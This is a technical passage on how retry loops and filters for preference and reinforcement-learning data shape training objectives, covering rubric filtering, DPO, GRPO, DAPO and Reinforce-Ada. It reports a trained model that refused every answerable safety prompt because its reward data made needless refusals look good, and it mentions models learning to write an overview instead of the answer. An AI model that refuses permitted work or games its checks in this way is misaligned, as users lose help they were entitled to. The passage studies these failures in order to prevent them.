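Some pipelines select in the opposite direction. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), a rejected response must either fail at least one essential criterion or get only partial credit on at least two. For each instruction, the method then keeps the four qualifying pairs with the largest difference in total reward, which favours responses that fail many criteria at once. In the medical example, the worst of eight responses fails 2.3 criteria on average, compared with 1.5 for a rejected response from the simple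 loop.

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) instead compares each pair's difference on the taught criterion with its difference in overall quality, and favours pairs in which the criterion accounts for more of the overall difference. High-scoring pairs gave better results than the same amount of data from low-scoring pairs. The measure also helps when the responses come from models of different sizes, because differences in style can increase the overall difference without increasing the difference on the criterion.

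Another approach is to change the instruction. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes a method that splits an instruction into separate constraints and removes some at random. The response to the shortened instruction becomes the rejected one. If the developer removes a single constraint, the two responses should otherwise be similar. The model may meet the missing constraint anyway, so a judge still has to check whether it did. The two responses also come from slightly different instructions, and the shorter one may lead to a shorter answer.

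### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI decided in advance which faults each prompt's examples should have. They had about 6,700 safety prompts, some of which the model should refuse and others it should answer. They wanted four responses of set kinds for each prompt. If the model should refuse, these could be an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as judgmental language, and one response with the forbidden content.

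A model trained only to be helpful wrote each response from a prompt describing the kind required. Automated graders then checked that each response had the intended traits, and the pipeline resampled any that didn't. This retry loop has a separate target for each of the four places, and it can supply a kind of bad example that the model would almost never produce without being told to.

Each kind of response has its own instructions, so this is also a source mismatch. It probably did less harm here than it would have in DPO, because the comparisons only set the weights of a small linear model. That model had 18 to 23 inputs, depending on the type of prompt, and most were the grader's probabilities for yes-or-no statements about the response. The model couldn't give weight to a stylistic habit that affected none of these inputs.

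Mu and colleagues added the linear model's output to the score from an ordinary reward model. They chose the weights to make the total reward for each better response at least one point higher than for each worse one. About 300 prompts per category were enough to do this well. They also fine-tuned the language model directly on the ideal responses, which could have taught it patterns the instructions had left in those responses.

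In a human evaluation, the trained model avoided forbidden content 97.3% of the time and avoided needless refusals 97.0% of the time. A baseline trained on human-labelled safety data scored 100% and 84.7%.

#### The model that refused everything

The first version of that baseline did much worse. It refused every evaluation prompt it should have answered, which also gave it a perfect safety score.

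Annotators produced its training data by sampling four responses to each safety prompt and rating them from 1 to 7. They were instructed to make the ratings as varied as possible, resampling individual responses if necessary. But they had no target for how many of the answerable prompts should have a refusal among their bad examples, and only a third did. Since the data had equal numbers of prompts to answer and prompts to refuse outright, refusals appeared as good examples about three times as often as they appeared as bad ones.

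The reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards refusing. The safety comparisons that caused this were only about 1% of the reward model's training data.

The annotation instructions caused this gap, but an automated loop that accepts any failure can leave the same one. Varied ratings don't guarantee varied faults, just as a high yield in the medical example doesn't guarantee any examples of missing advice. If the bad examples for an answerable prompt are all incomplete or badly written answers, they do nothing to offset the refusals that count as good examples on dangerous prompts.

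To repair the data, Mu and colleagues replaced one less-than-ideal response for each answerable prompt with a refusal from a handmade list of about 50. The retrained model no longer refused everything, and it became the baseline that scored 84.7%. But the repair introduced a new source mismatch, because the listed refusals appeared only as bad examples. The reward model might have learned to recognise those wordings instead of needless refusals in general. This could be one reason the retrained model still refused about 15% of the prompts it should have answered, but Mu and colleagues didn't test it.

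A count made before training could have revealed the problem. *RubricOpt* (2026) counts, for each factor in a rubric, how many pairs differ on it and how often the difference agrees with the label. For the OpenAI data, the developer would have had to count answerable prompts separately, because refusing is right for some prompts and wrong for others.

### Checklist-based training

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a different list of criteria for each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote yes-or-no requirements for 130,000 instructions from real users. One requirement for a request to translate a sentence was that the text be in Spanish. A 7-billion-parameter model then wrote two responses to each instruction.

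The larger model scores each response from 0 to 100 on every requirement, averaging 25 attempts, and a program also checks any requirement that code can verify exactly. The method keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single requirement. In each pair, the response with the higher weighted average over all requirements becomes the chosen one, and the smaller model trains on these pairs with DPO.

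This rule ensures a large difference on at least one requirement, but it doesn't limit the differences on the others. A response that is much worse on the requirement that got the pair selected can still be labeled as the chosen one if it is better on the others.

Training nevertheless improved scores on all five benchmarks in the study, which none of the alternative sources of feedback did. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%.

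The choice of filter seems to have mattered little. The paper compared two rules for selecting pairs, one using their largest difference on a single requirement and the other using their difference in overall score. The two rules gave almost the same results when each discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs. When either rule discarded 90%, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks. The paper concludes that some of the pairs with smaller differences are worth keeping. But discarding 90% also leaves far less data, which could explain the fall by itself. Training on a random tenth of the pairs would help separate the two explanations.

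A checklist also can't control differences that none of its requirements cover. In early experiments, models sometimes learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Every checklist therefore also requires the response to address the request directly and suit its context.

### Selecting the rubrics themselves

When a language model writes the rubrics, developers often filter them too, since a bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter judges on pairs in which the worse response had the more appealing style. Without a rubric, the judges were right 50.3% and 61.0% of the time. Rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly raised their accuracy to 58.5% and 74.7%, while rubrics it rated poorly lowered it to 39.6% and 49.3%.

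Their method, C2, builds contrastive pairs out of rubrics. It starts with two responses whose correct ranking is known and measures how strongly a judge favours that ranking:

$$m = \log P(\text{correct verdict}) - \log P(\text{wrong verdict}).$$

The method measures this margin once without a rubric, giving $m_0$, and once with each of 16 sampled rubrics. A rubric counts as helpful if $m > \max(0, m_0)$, so the judge must be right and more confident of the right answer than without a rubric. It counts as misleading if $m < \min(0, m_0)$. The method then pairs the highest-margin helpful rubric with the lowest-margin misleading one. If either kind is missing, it samples up to five more rounds, and drops the example if one is still missing.

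In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler test. They show a language model a prompt and its responses, ranked by preference, and ask for a rubric that explains the ranking. The rubric combines explicit requirements, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, with general principles, such as using original expressions. A judge then compares the responses using the rubric. For an ordinary pair, they keep the rubric only if the judge reproduces the known label. For a longer list of responses, the judge must get at least half of the comparisons right, and they keep only the comparisons it got right.

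The two filters treat the same rubric differently:

| Verdict without the rubric | Verdict with the rubric | C2 | OpenRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, more confident | Helpful | Keeps |
| Right | Right, less confident | Not used | Keeps |
| Right | Wrong | Misleading | Drops |
| Wrong | Right | Helpful | Keeps |
| Wrong | Wrong, less confident | Not used | Drops |
| Wrong | Wrong, more confident | Misleading | Drops |

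C2 therefore drops examples on which the judge's verdict hardly depends on the rubric. Some may be so clear that no sampled rubric misleads the judge, and others so hard that none helps. From 5,000 examples, Kawabata and Sugawara kept 4,903 with the weaker of their two models and 4,648 with the stronger one. C2 may have dropped more examples with the stronger model because that model was harder to mislead, but the counts don't show whether helpful or misleading rubrics were missing.

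OpenRubrics drops examples on which the judge disagrees with the label. Some of these have bad rubrics, but others may have a wrong label or a good rubric that the judge misapplied. The remaining examples lean towards comparisons that are already easy for the judge, and a useless rubric can pass this filter if the judge would have reached the right verdict without it. This could happen often, since Kawabata and Sugawara found that most rubrics sampled from their models barely changed the judge's confidence. OpenRubrics acknowledges that its rubrics may still reflect biases in the underlying models and data.

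Neither filter directly tests whether a rubric describes good answers. In C2, a rubric that happens to favour some superficial feature of the better response counts as helpful. Kawabata and Sugawara checked 80 rubrics from before training and 80 from after, without knowing which were which. The share with no errors rose from 35.0% to 52.5%, but the share with requirements beyond the prompt's scope also rose, from 12.5% to 18.8%. They attribute the second increase to training the model to write rubrics that separate responses more sharply, but it is only from 10 rubrics to 15, so it could be chance.

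Keeping the misleading rubrics appears to improve accuracy. Without them, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 64.5% to 60.9% for the weaker model and from 83.5% to 80.7% for the stronger one. Removing either of the method's other main components caused a smaller drop. The difference may not be due to the misleading rubrics alone, because removing them also meant replacing DPO with ordinary fine-tuning for the model that writes rubrics.

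Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, filter rubrics without preference labels. They compare how often a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion in five draft rubrics, then choose the draft with the largest average gap in the stronger model's favour. When they add criteria from the other drafts, they leave out any that every sample response meets. They also remove criteria that the weaker model meets over 10 percentage points more often than the stronger one.

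That last rule catches criteria that reward bad answers, but it could also remove valid criteria on which stronger models do worse. For example, if the stronger model flatters users more often, the rule may discard a criterion against flattery.

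## What objective the surviving pairs optimise

The number of surviving pairs from a prompt doesn't show how much those pairs change the model. Relative to ordinary reward training, a pair from a prompt the model almost never gets right raises the pass rate far more, on average, than a pair from a prompt it gets right half the time. The retry loop therefore favours hard prompts when measured by the total effect of their pairs, even though it keeps fewer pairs from them.

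### What one pair does on average

The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$, $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the direction that increases the probability of $y$ fastest. Training on a pair moves the parameters along $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$, towards the chosen response $y_w$ and away from the rejected response $y_l$.

The average of this difference has a simple form if the pairs are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote both responses. The derivation also assumes independent draws, a pass rate $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, and a judge that doesn't change during training. As before, $p(y)$ is the probability that the judge accepts response $y$.

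1. The pass rate is $p = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,p(y)$. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\, s$, so $\nabla p = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,p(y)\,s(y)$.
2. The chosen response is $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,p(y)/p$. Its average gradient is therefore $\nabla p/p$.
3. The probabilities of all responses always sum to one, so $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,s(y) = 0$. Subtracting the sum in step 1 leaves $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,(1-p(y))\,s(y) = -\nabla p$. The rejected response is $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,(1-p(y))/(1-p)$, so its average gradient is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$.
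4. The difference between the two is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)} = \nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On average, then, a pair raises the log-odds of a desired response. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same expression in an analysis of reinforcement learning.

The average push is $4\nabla p$ at $p = 0.5$ and $101\nabla p$ at $p = 0.01$. Of that 101, 100 comes from making the rare desired response more likely and 1 from making the common undesired response less likely.

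$\nabla p$ itself usually shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. In the simplest case, where the model's only parameter is the log-odds, $\nabla p = p(1-p)$ and every pair has the same average push of 1. A pair from a hard prompt is therefore "stronger" only relative to training that raises the expected reward, which would barely change the pass rate of a prompt that starts at 1%.

### Multiplying by the yield

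A prompt produces a pair only with probability $Y_N(p)$, so its average contribution is the yield times the push:

$$Y_N(p)\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

With a cap of $N = 2$, the yield is $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $2\nabla p$. If a desired response earns a reward of 1 and an undesired one earns 0, the expected reward is $p$, so $2\nabla p$ is the gradient of expected reward, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb. A cap of 3 has the same objective, because its yield is $3p(1-p)$. With no cap, the yield is 1 and the contribution is the full gradient of the log-odds.

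Other caps fall in between. Dividing the yield by $p(1-p)$ gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla p$:

$$w_N(p) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-2}\big(p^t + (1-p)^t\big).$$

Integrating this gives the objective itself:

$$J_N(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $p^k$ is the chance that $k$ responses all pass, and $1-(1-p)^k$ is the chance that at least one does. A higher cap adds terms with larger $k$, which more strongly reward near-perfect reliability on easy prompts and occasional success on hard ones.

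The weight $w_N$ is one more than the expected number of draws with a cap of $N-1$. At $N = 8$, each draw contributes between 1.0 and 1.3 units of $\nabla p$ on average, whatever the pass rate. The loop gives more weight to prompts with extreme pass rates because it makes more draws for them.

| Pass rate $p$ | Yield, $N=8$ | Average push per pair | Average push per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.008 | $1{,}001\,\nabla p$ | $8.0\,\nabla p$ |
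| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | $101\,\nabla p$ | $7.8\,\nabla p$ |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.34 | $21\,\nabla p$ | $7.1\,\nabla p$ |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.57 | $11\,\nabla p$ | $6.3\,\nabla p$ |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.83 | $6.3\,\nabla p$ | $5.2\,\nabla p$ |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | $4.0\,\nabla p$ | $4.0\,\nabla p$ |

From the bottom row to the top, the yield falls by a factor of more than 120, but the average push per prompt doubles.

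In the earlier pool of 100 prompts, each group's share depends heavily on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the pool | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Surviving pairs, $N=8$ | 6% | 73% | 21% |
| Total weight on $\nabla p$, $N=8$ | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Total weight on $\nabla p$, no cap | 91% | 4% | 5% |

Training on expected reward would weight every prompt equally, as in the first row. A cap of 8 gives hard prompts more weight than that, even though they supply few pairs, but less than the log-odds objective in the last row would.

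These are averages over many runs of the loop. In a single run, about 3 of the 40 hard prompts produce a pair and the other 37 contribute nothing. The strong push from those three pairs helps with the other 37 only if learning one hard problem helps with the rest. The push is also noisy because it comes from very few responses. In addition, $p$ is the pass rate according to the judge, including the judge's mistakes. A larger share of accepted responses are wrong on hard prompts, so the strongest pushes may come from the least reliable labels.

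### The first DPO step and the later ones

For one pair, a step that lowers the DPO loss moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\,\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

At the start of training, when the model equals its reference copy, every pair's gradient is scaled by the same factor, $\beta/2$. If the reference model also generated the pairs, the average first step is $\beta/2$ times the gradient of the log-odds. This holds exactly only if the developer sampled at a temperature of 1 without cutting off unlikely words, because any other setting draws from a slightly different distribution than the one training adjusts.

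After the first step, the factor in front starts to vary between pairs. When $\beta$ times the difference in logarithms reaches 2 for a pair, the factor falls to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, about a quarter of its original value. The model also moves away from the distribution that produced the stored responses. Step 3 of the derivation then fails, because the current model's gradients no longer average to zero over responses from the old model. Developers can restore the result by generating new pairs with the updated model.

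The cap matters less if training continues to the optimum. According to the theorem by Pan and colleagues described earlier, DPO on same-source pairs converges to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(p(y)/(1-p(y))\big)^{1/\beta}$. Neither the prompt's pass rate nor the cap appears in this formula. If the model is flexible enough and a prompt has plenty of pairs, the number of pairs affects how fast training converges but not the policy it reaches. In practice, though, prompts compete for the same parameters, training stops early and some prompts have no pairs, so the prompts' relative weights still matter.

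### GRPO makes a similar comparison within a group

Group-based reinforcement learning has the same structure, with more than two responses on each prompt. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If four are correct, the correct ones get 1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all eight receive the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so the group has no effect.

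With rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that the update for a group with $k$ correct responses is exactly

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\, s(y_i) = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. The term in brackets is the contrast from the pair derivation, with averages in place of single responses. The term in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an evenly split group has the largest coefficient.

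For very large groups, the coefficient approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Multiplying it by the contrast gives $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this objective and several others in the same way in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, optimises the expected reward. Its gradient is scaled down by a factor of $(G-1)/G$, according to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), because the group mean includes each response's own reward. Dividing by the variance instead gives approximately the log-odds, the same objective as a retry loop with no cap.

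The next table compares the weights on $\nabla p$, scaled so that each method gives a weight of 1 at $p = 0.5$:

| Method | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, or a retry loop with a cap of 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Retry loop, cap of 8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| GRPO, very large group | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
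| Retry loop, no cap | 25 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Sample until a desired response appears, train only on it | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The last row is the gradient of $\log p$. Davis and Recht prove that sampling until a fixed number of correct responses appear, then fine-tuning on those, gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient. Unlike the two-sided methods, this method puts little weight on prompts the model already handles well.

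*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applied GRPO's weighting to the measured solve rates of 215,608 maths problems and found that dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of gradient weight on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. Small groups produce only part of this effect. At a pass rate of 5%, a group of eight gives 54% of the push that a very large group would, and a group needs 69 responses to reach 95%.

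Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain expected reward. They point out that all the objectives increase with $p$, so all have the same best model for a single prompt. A flexible enough model would also reach the same optimum across all prompts under any of them, by always answering correctly. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better option varies by task.

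*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for $\log p$ because it matches the usual objective in supervised learning, the log-probability of the correct label. Davis and Recht accept that comparison only when a prompt has one correct answer. A maths problem with a single final answer qualifies if one treats the reasoning as a hidden step, but a request that many responses could satisfy doesn't.

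### What DAPO does with uniform groups

The algorithm in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matches the earlier description of dynamic sampling. It discards uniform groups and samples more batches of prompts until it has enough groups for a training step. *Selective Rollout* (2026) and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describe dynamic sampling the same way.

Xu and Ding describe DAPO's method as resampling the same prompt, possibly because of a sentence in the DAPO paper about continuing to sample until the batch is full. Whether the same prompt is resampled affects the objective, because extra tries would give extreme prompts more weight.

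Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with 512 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time, measuring accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. They added dynamic sampling last, and it raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. Since they tested it only on top of the other changes, it might add less on its own.

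They also report that the model reached the same accuracy sooner, despite the extra sampling. Xu and Ding caution that published curves for dynamic sampling are usually plotted against learning steps, and that there can be about five times as many sampling steps. When Okonkwo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model, 300 updates took 41.6 hours with dynamic sampling and 19.8 hours with plain GRPO. Dynamic sampling generated 2.4 times as many responses and raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 44.1% to 45.7%.

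### Does discarding groups change the objective?

Xiong and colleagues argue that because DAPO uses a fixed group size, very hard and very easy prompts will usually produce uniform groups, which it then discards, "biasing training toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems". As an example, they give the chance that a group of eight contains no correct response at a pass rate of 10% as $0.9^8 \approx 19\%$. The correct value is 43%, so the loss looks more serious than they suggest.

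Okonkwo and colleagues argue that discarding makes no difference to the objective. A uniform group has no gradient, so removing it subtracts nothing. The remaining effect comes from drawing extra prompts to fill the batch. They handle this with Wald's identity, a result from probability theory about adding up a random number of independent terms. The expected total is the expected number of terms times the average term, provided that the decision to stop depends only on what has already appeared. Dynamic sampling meets this condition. If it draws $T$ prompts to fill $B$ places, its expected step is

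$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[T]}{B}\times(\text{the average GRPO update over all prompts}).$$

The step is therefore larger, but it points in the same direction on average.

In the pool of 100 prompts, plain GRPO with groups of eight gets a signal from about 3 hard prompts, 40 middling ones and 11 easy ones. Dynamic sampling has to draw about 185 prompts to fill all 100 places, and it keeps about 6 hard, 73 middling and 21 easy ones. The proportions are the same, but the average step is 1.85 times as large.

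Okonkwo et al. are right about the filter, and Xiong et al. about the fixed group size. With eight tries, a prompt with a 1% pass rate produces no contrast 92% of the time. In those cases, plain GRPO loses the prompt's signal before any filter runs, and drawing other prompts doesn't recover it. Both methods give hard prompts too little weight for optimising an objective such as $\log p$, but slightly too much for optimising expected reward.

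The Wald argument assumes that the system draws each new prompt independently from the same pool and averages over a fixed number of groups. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, so changes in response length can alter the relative weights. It also uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent size. This would cancel most of a constant 1.85-fold increase in gradient size, so the benefit may come mainly from less noise in each batch.

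Other filters do change the objective. Keeping only groups with two to five correct responses out of eight removes groups that had a gradient. Choosing prompts in advance by their past pass rates also removes such groups, and Okonkwo and colleagues do this deliberately in their method. Before comparing methods, Xiong and colleagues removed training problems that the base model solved in none of 16 tries or in more than 37.5% of them.

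The same argument applies to preference data. A developer who drops prompts without a pair and draws new ones from the same source gets a larger dataset with the same mix of prompts, so the objective is still $J_N$. To change the objective, the developer would need to use a different cap or explicit weights.

### Sampling until a group has both outcomes

The balanced version of Reinforce-Ada, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose, brings the retry loop into reinforcement learning. For each batch of prompts, it works as follows:

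1. The model writes a round of responses to every prompt still in progress.
2. A prompt is finished once it has a set number of correct and incorrect responses, such as eight of each, or reaches a cap. The main experiments used a cap of 32.
3. The average reward over all the responses to a prompt, $\hat{p}$, becomes its baseline. (This average comes from a sample that stopped at a chosen moment, which affects how well it estimates $p$.)
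4. The system keeps only $n$ responses for the update, half correct and half incorrect if possible. In the main experiments $n$ was 4.
5. Each response it keeps has an advantage of $r_i - \hat{p}$.

The paper's pseudocode ends there, but its formula for the final gradient also multiplies the result by $1/\hat{p}$. Xiong and colleagues say this factor restores the $\log p$ objective, because keeping the same number of responses for every prompt removes the extra weight that hard prompts gained from extra sampling.

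The pair derivation can check this. Suppose that the two halves always fill and that $\hat{p}$ equals $p$. Half the responses then have an average gradient of $\nabla p/p$ and an advantage of $1-p$, and the other half have $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ and $-p$. Their combined average is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1-p}{p} + \frac{p}{1-p}\right)\nabla p = \left(\frac{1}{2p(1-p)} - 1\right)\nabla p.$$

The factor is 1 at $p = 0.5$, 4.6 at $p = 0.1$ and 49.5 at $p = 0.01$. For hard prompts, this is very close to the $\log p$ weights, which are 1, 5 and 50 at the same values of $p$. Selecting equal halves has already restored the extra weight, so multiplying by $1/\hat{p}$ applies it a second time. The weight at $p = 0.01$ would then be about 2,500 times the weight at $p = 0.5$. The cap prevents a ratio that large, because $\hat{p}$ can't be below 1/32 for a prompt with at least one correct response. The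 $1/\hat{p}$ weight would be about right if the $n$ responses were a random sample of those collected.

On easy prompts, the pseudocode version behaves like the log-odds, giving high weight to rare mistakes. This may help explain why the balanced version did better than a one-sided version that stops after finding enough correct responses. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to late training, when correct responses are plentiful and the one-sided version stops too early to find mistakes. The number of samples the balanced version needs falls at first but rises again after about 300 steps, as mistakes become harder to find.

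The table shows average accuracy on four sets of maths problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, after 600 training steps:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 responses | 45.3% |
| DAPO | 45.9% |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 46.1% |
| Reinforce-Ada, stops after enough correct responses | 46.1% |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 47.3% |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced | 47.6% |

The balanced version beat four-response GRPO by 2.3 points, but each step took 290 seconds instead of 102, so GRPO could have run 2.8 times as many steps in the same time. The balanced version led 16-response GRPO by only 0.3 points, though it generated fewer responses and trained on only four per prompt. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 54.6% against 53.3% for GRPO, and its steps took 1.6 times as long. Its advantage on the small model grew to 3.6 points when the training set contained only problems that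 the base model had solved once or twice in 16 tries.

Xiong and colleagues also compared the methods on 5,000 of the harder training problems, grouped by how often the base model solved them in 16 tries:

| Base model's success | Problems | GRPO | DAPO | Reinforce-Ada, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 984 | 34.1% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Up to 20% | 3,082 | 46.4% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| 20% to 50% | 870 | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
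| Over 50% | 63 | 68.7% | 55.8% | 71.5% |

In the first three groups of problems, DAPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other, which fits the claim that the filter doesn't change the objective. DAPO did much worse on the easiest problems, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because it discards prompts with high pass rates. But plain GRPO doesn't learn from a prompt either when all its sampled responses get the same reward. The gap is also only about eight problems out of 63.

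The balanced version beats GRPO by 2.6 points on the hardest problems, 0.8 points on the third group and 2.9 points on the easiest. This pattern fits a log-odds weighting, which should produce larger gains at both extremes. But the balanced version also sampled more responses than GRPO for each update, which could have raised its accuracy under any weighting.

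## Measuring the bias in a dataset

The calculations so far assume a known pass rate. With a real dataset, the developer has to estimate it, and the finished pairs aren't enough to do that because they don't show how many draws each pair took and they leave out the prompts that never produced a pair.

### What to log

The loop should save every draw, including the ones it doesn't use. Each row should record the prompt and its category, the attempt number, the response, the judge's label and any score, and the settings (model version, instruction, temperature and judge). For each prompt, the log should also record why the loop stopped.

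Recording who or what wrote each response makes it easy to spot when chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports that experts wrote the chosen response in 4,899 of its 5,386 preference pairs, or 91%, while several models supplied rejected responses. Anyone using that dataset can see in advance that a model might learn to recognise the experts' style.

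The log also lets the developer compare retained prompts with dropped ones. Suppose the loop runs on 1,000 prompts with a cap of 8, and the pass rates are 40% for dangerous requests, 99% for ordinary medical questions and 5% for hard legal questions. The expected counts are:

| Category | Prompts | Pair found | All desired | All undesired | Share of retained | Share of dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
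| Dangerous requests | 400 | 393 | 0 | 7 | 80% | 1% |
| Medical questions | 400 | 31 | 369 | 0 | 6% | 72% |
| Legal questions | 200 | 67 | 0 | 133 | 14% | 26% |
| Total | 1,000 | 491 | 369 | 140 | | |

Reporting only the overall yield of 49% would hide all of this. The table needs separate columns for the two kinds of dropped prompt because they need different remedies. The medical questions lack bad answers and the legal questions lack good ones.

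The model may still be able to produce desired responses to prompts in the "all undesired" column, since even a long run of failures doesn't prove that the pass rate is zero. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calculates that a problem with 5 successes in 256 attempts has about a 3% chance of yielding no successes when sampled again.

### A study that tabulates what it dropped

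*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) is a good example of how to report this kind of selection. A correctness probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether the model's answer is correct. Lu asked whether such probes detect that the answer is correct or only that the model judges it to be correct.

The study sampled eight answers per question and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong usable answer. It picked one of each at random, then asked the model whether each was correct. A pair stayed in only if the model was confident about both, whether or not its judgements were right. Each model started with 5,549 maths questions and 17,856 questions about film casts:

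| Model | Maths, right and wrong answer | Maths, also confident | Films, right and wrong answer | Films, also confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,703 (49%) | 2,307 (42%) | 1,101 (6%) | 912 (5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,394 (61%) | 1,539 (28%) | 3,682 (21%) | 2,780 (16%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2,605 (47%) | 2,370 (43%) | 1,766 (10%) | 1,660 (9%) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1,584 (29%) | 362 (7%) | 1,093 (6%) | 508 (3%) |

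The probe component associated with the model's opinion carried over between maths and films in all four models, while the component associated with real correctness didn't. Lu states that the result applies only to questions that pass both filters and doesn't estimate how often opinion and correctness conflict in ordinary output. This limit matters because, as the table shows, the film result for OLMo rests on 3% of the questions. Lu also drew a second set of pairs for one model and found the same pattern, which helps rule out a lucky choice of responses as the explanation.

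The maths questions had already gone through a filter. A smaller model tried each of 16,700 questions eight times, and Lu removed those it always solved and those with the longest responses. The filter kept 39% of the questions from GSM8K but only 12% of those from MATH, so MATH's share of the pool fell from 18% to 7%. Lu also tabulates these counts by source but doesn't separate the two reasons for removal, so it is unclear how many MATH questions were too easy for the smaller model and how many had responses that were too long.

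A preference dataset could include the same kind of statement, namely that its pairs represent prompts on which a named model, at stated settings, produced examples of both labels within the cap.

### Estimating the pass rate after the loop stops

Suppose a simpler loop stops at the first success, after $n$ attempts, and the developer reports $1/n$ as the pass rate. The average report is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{p(1-p)^{n-1}}{n} = \frac{-p\ln p}{1-p},$$

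which is 0.26 when the truth is 0.1. The first term of the sum explains the error. A prompt passes on its first attempt with probability $p$ and then gets an estimate of 1, which already contributes $p$ to the average. Every later success pushes the average above the true value.

The full retry loop has a similar bias. Suppose the true pass rate is 0.1 and the developer estimates it for each prompt by dividing successes by attempts. With no cap, the estimates average 0.21. With a cap of 8, they average 0.18 over all prompts but 0.31 over those that yield a pair, so a developer who looked only at those prompts would overestimate the pass rate threefold.

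The simplest unbiased estimate of a category's average pass rate is the share of first responses that pass, because every prompt has exactly one first response, whatever the loop does next. Dividing all successes by all attempts can bias the estimate, because prompts with extreme pass rates get more attempts. In the earlier pool of 100 prompts, that ratio would be about 31% with a cap of 8, while the true average is 38%.

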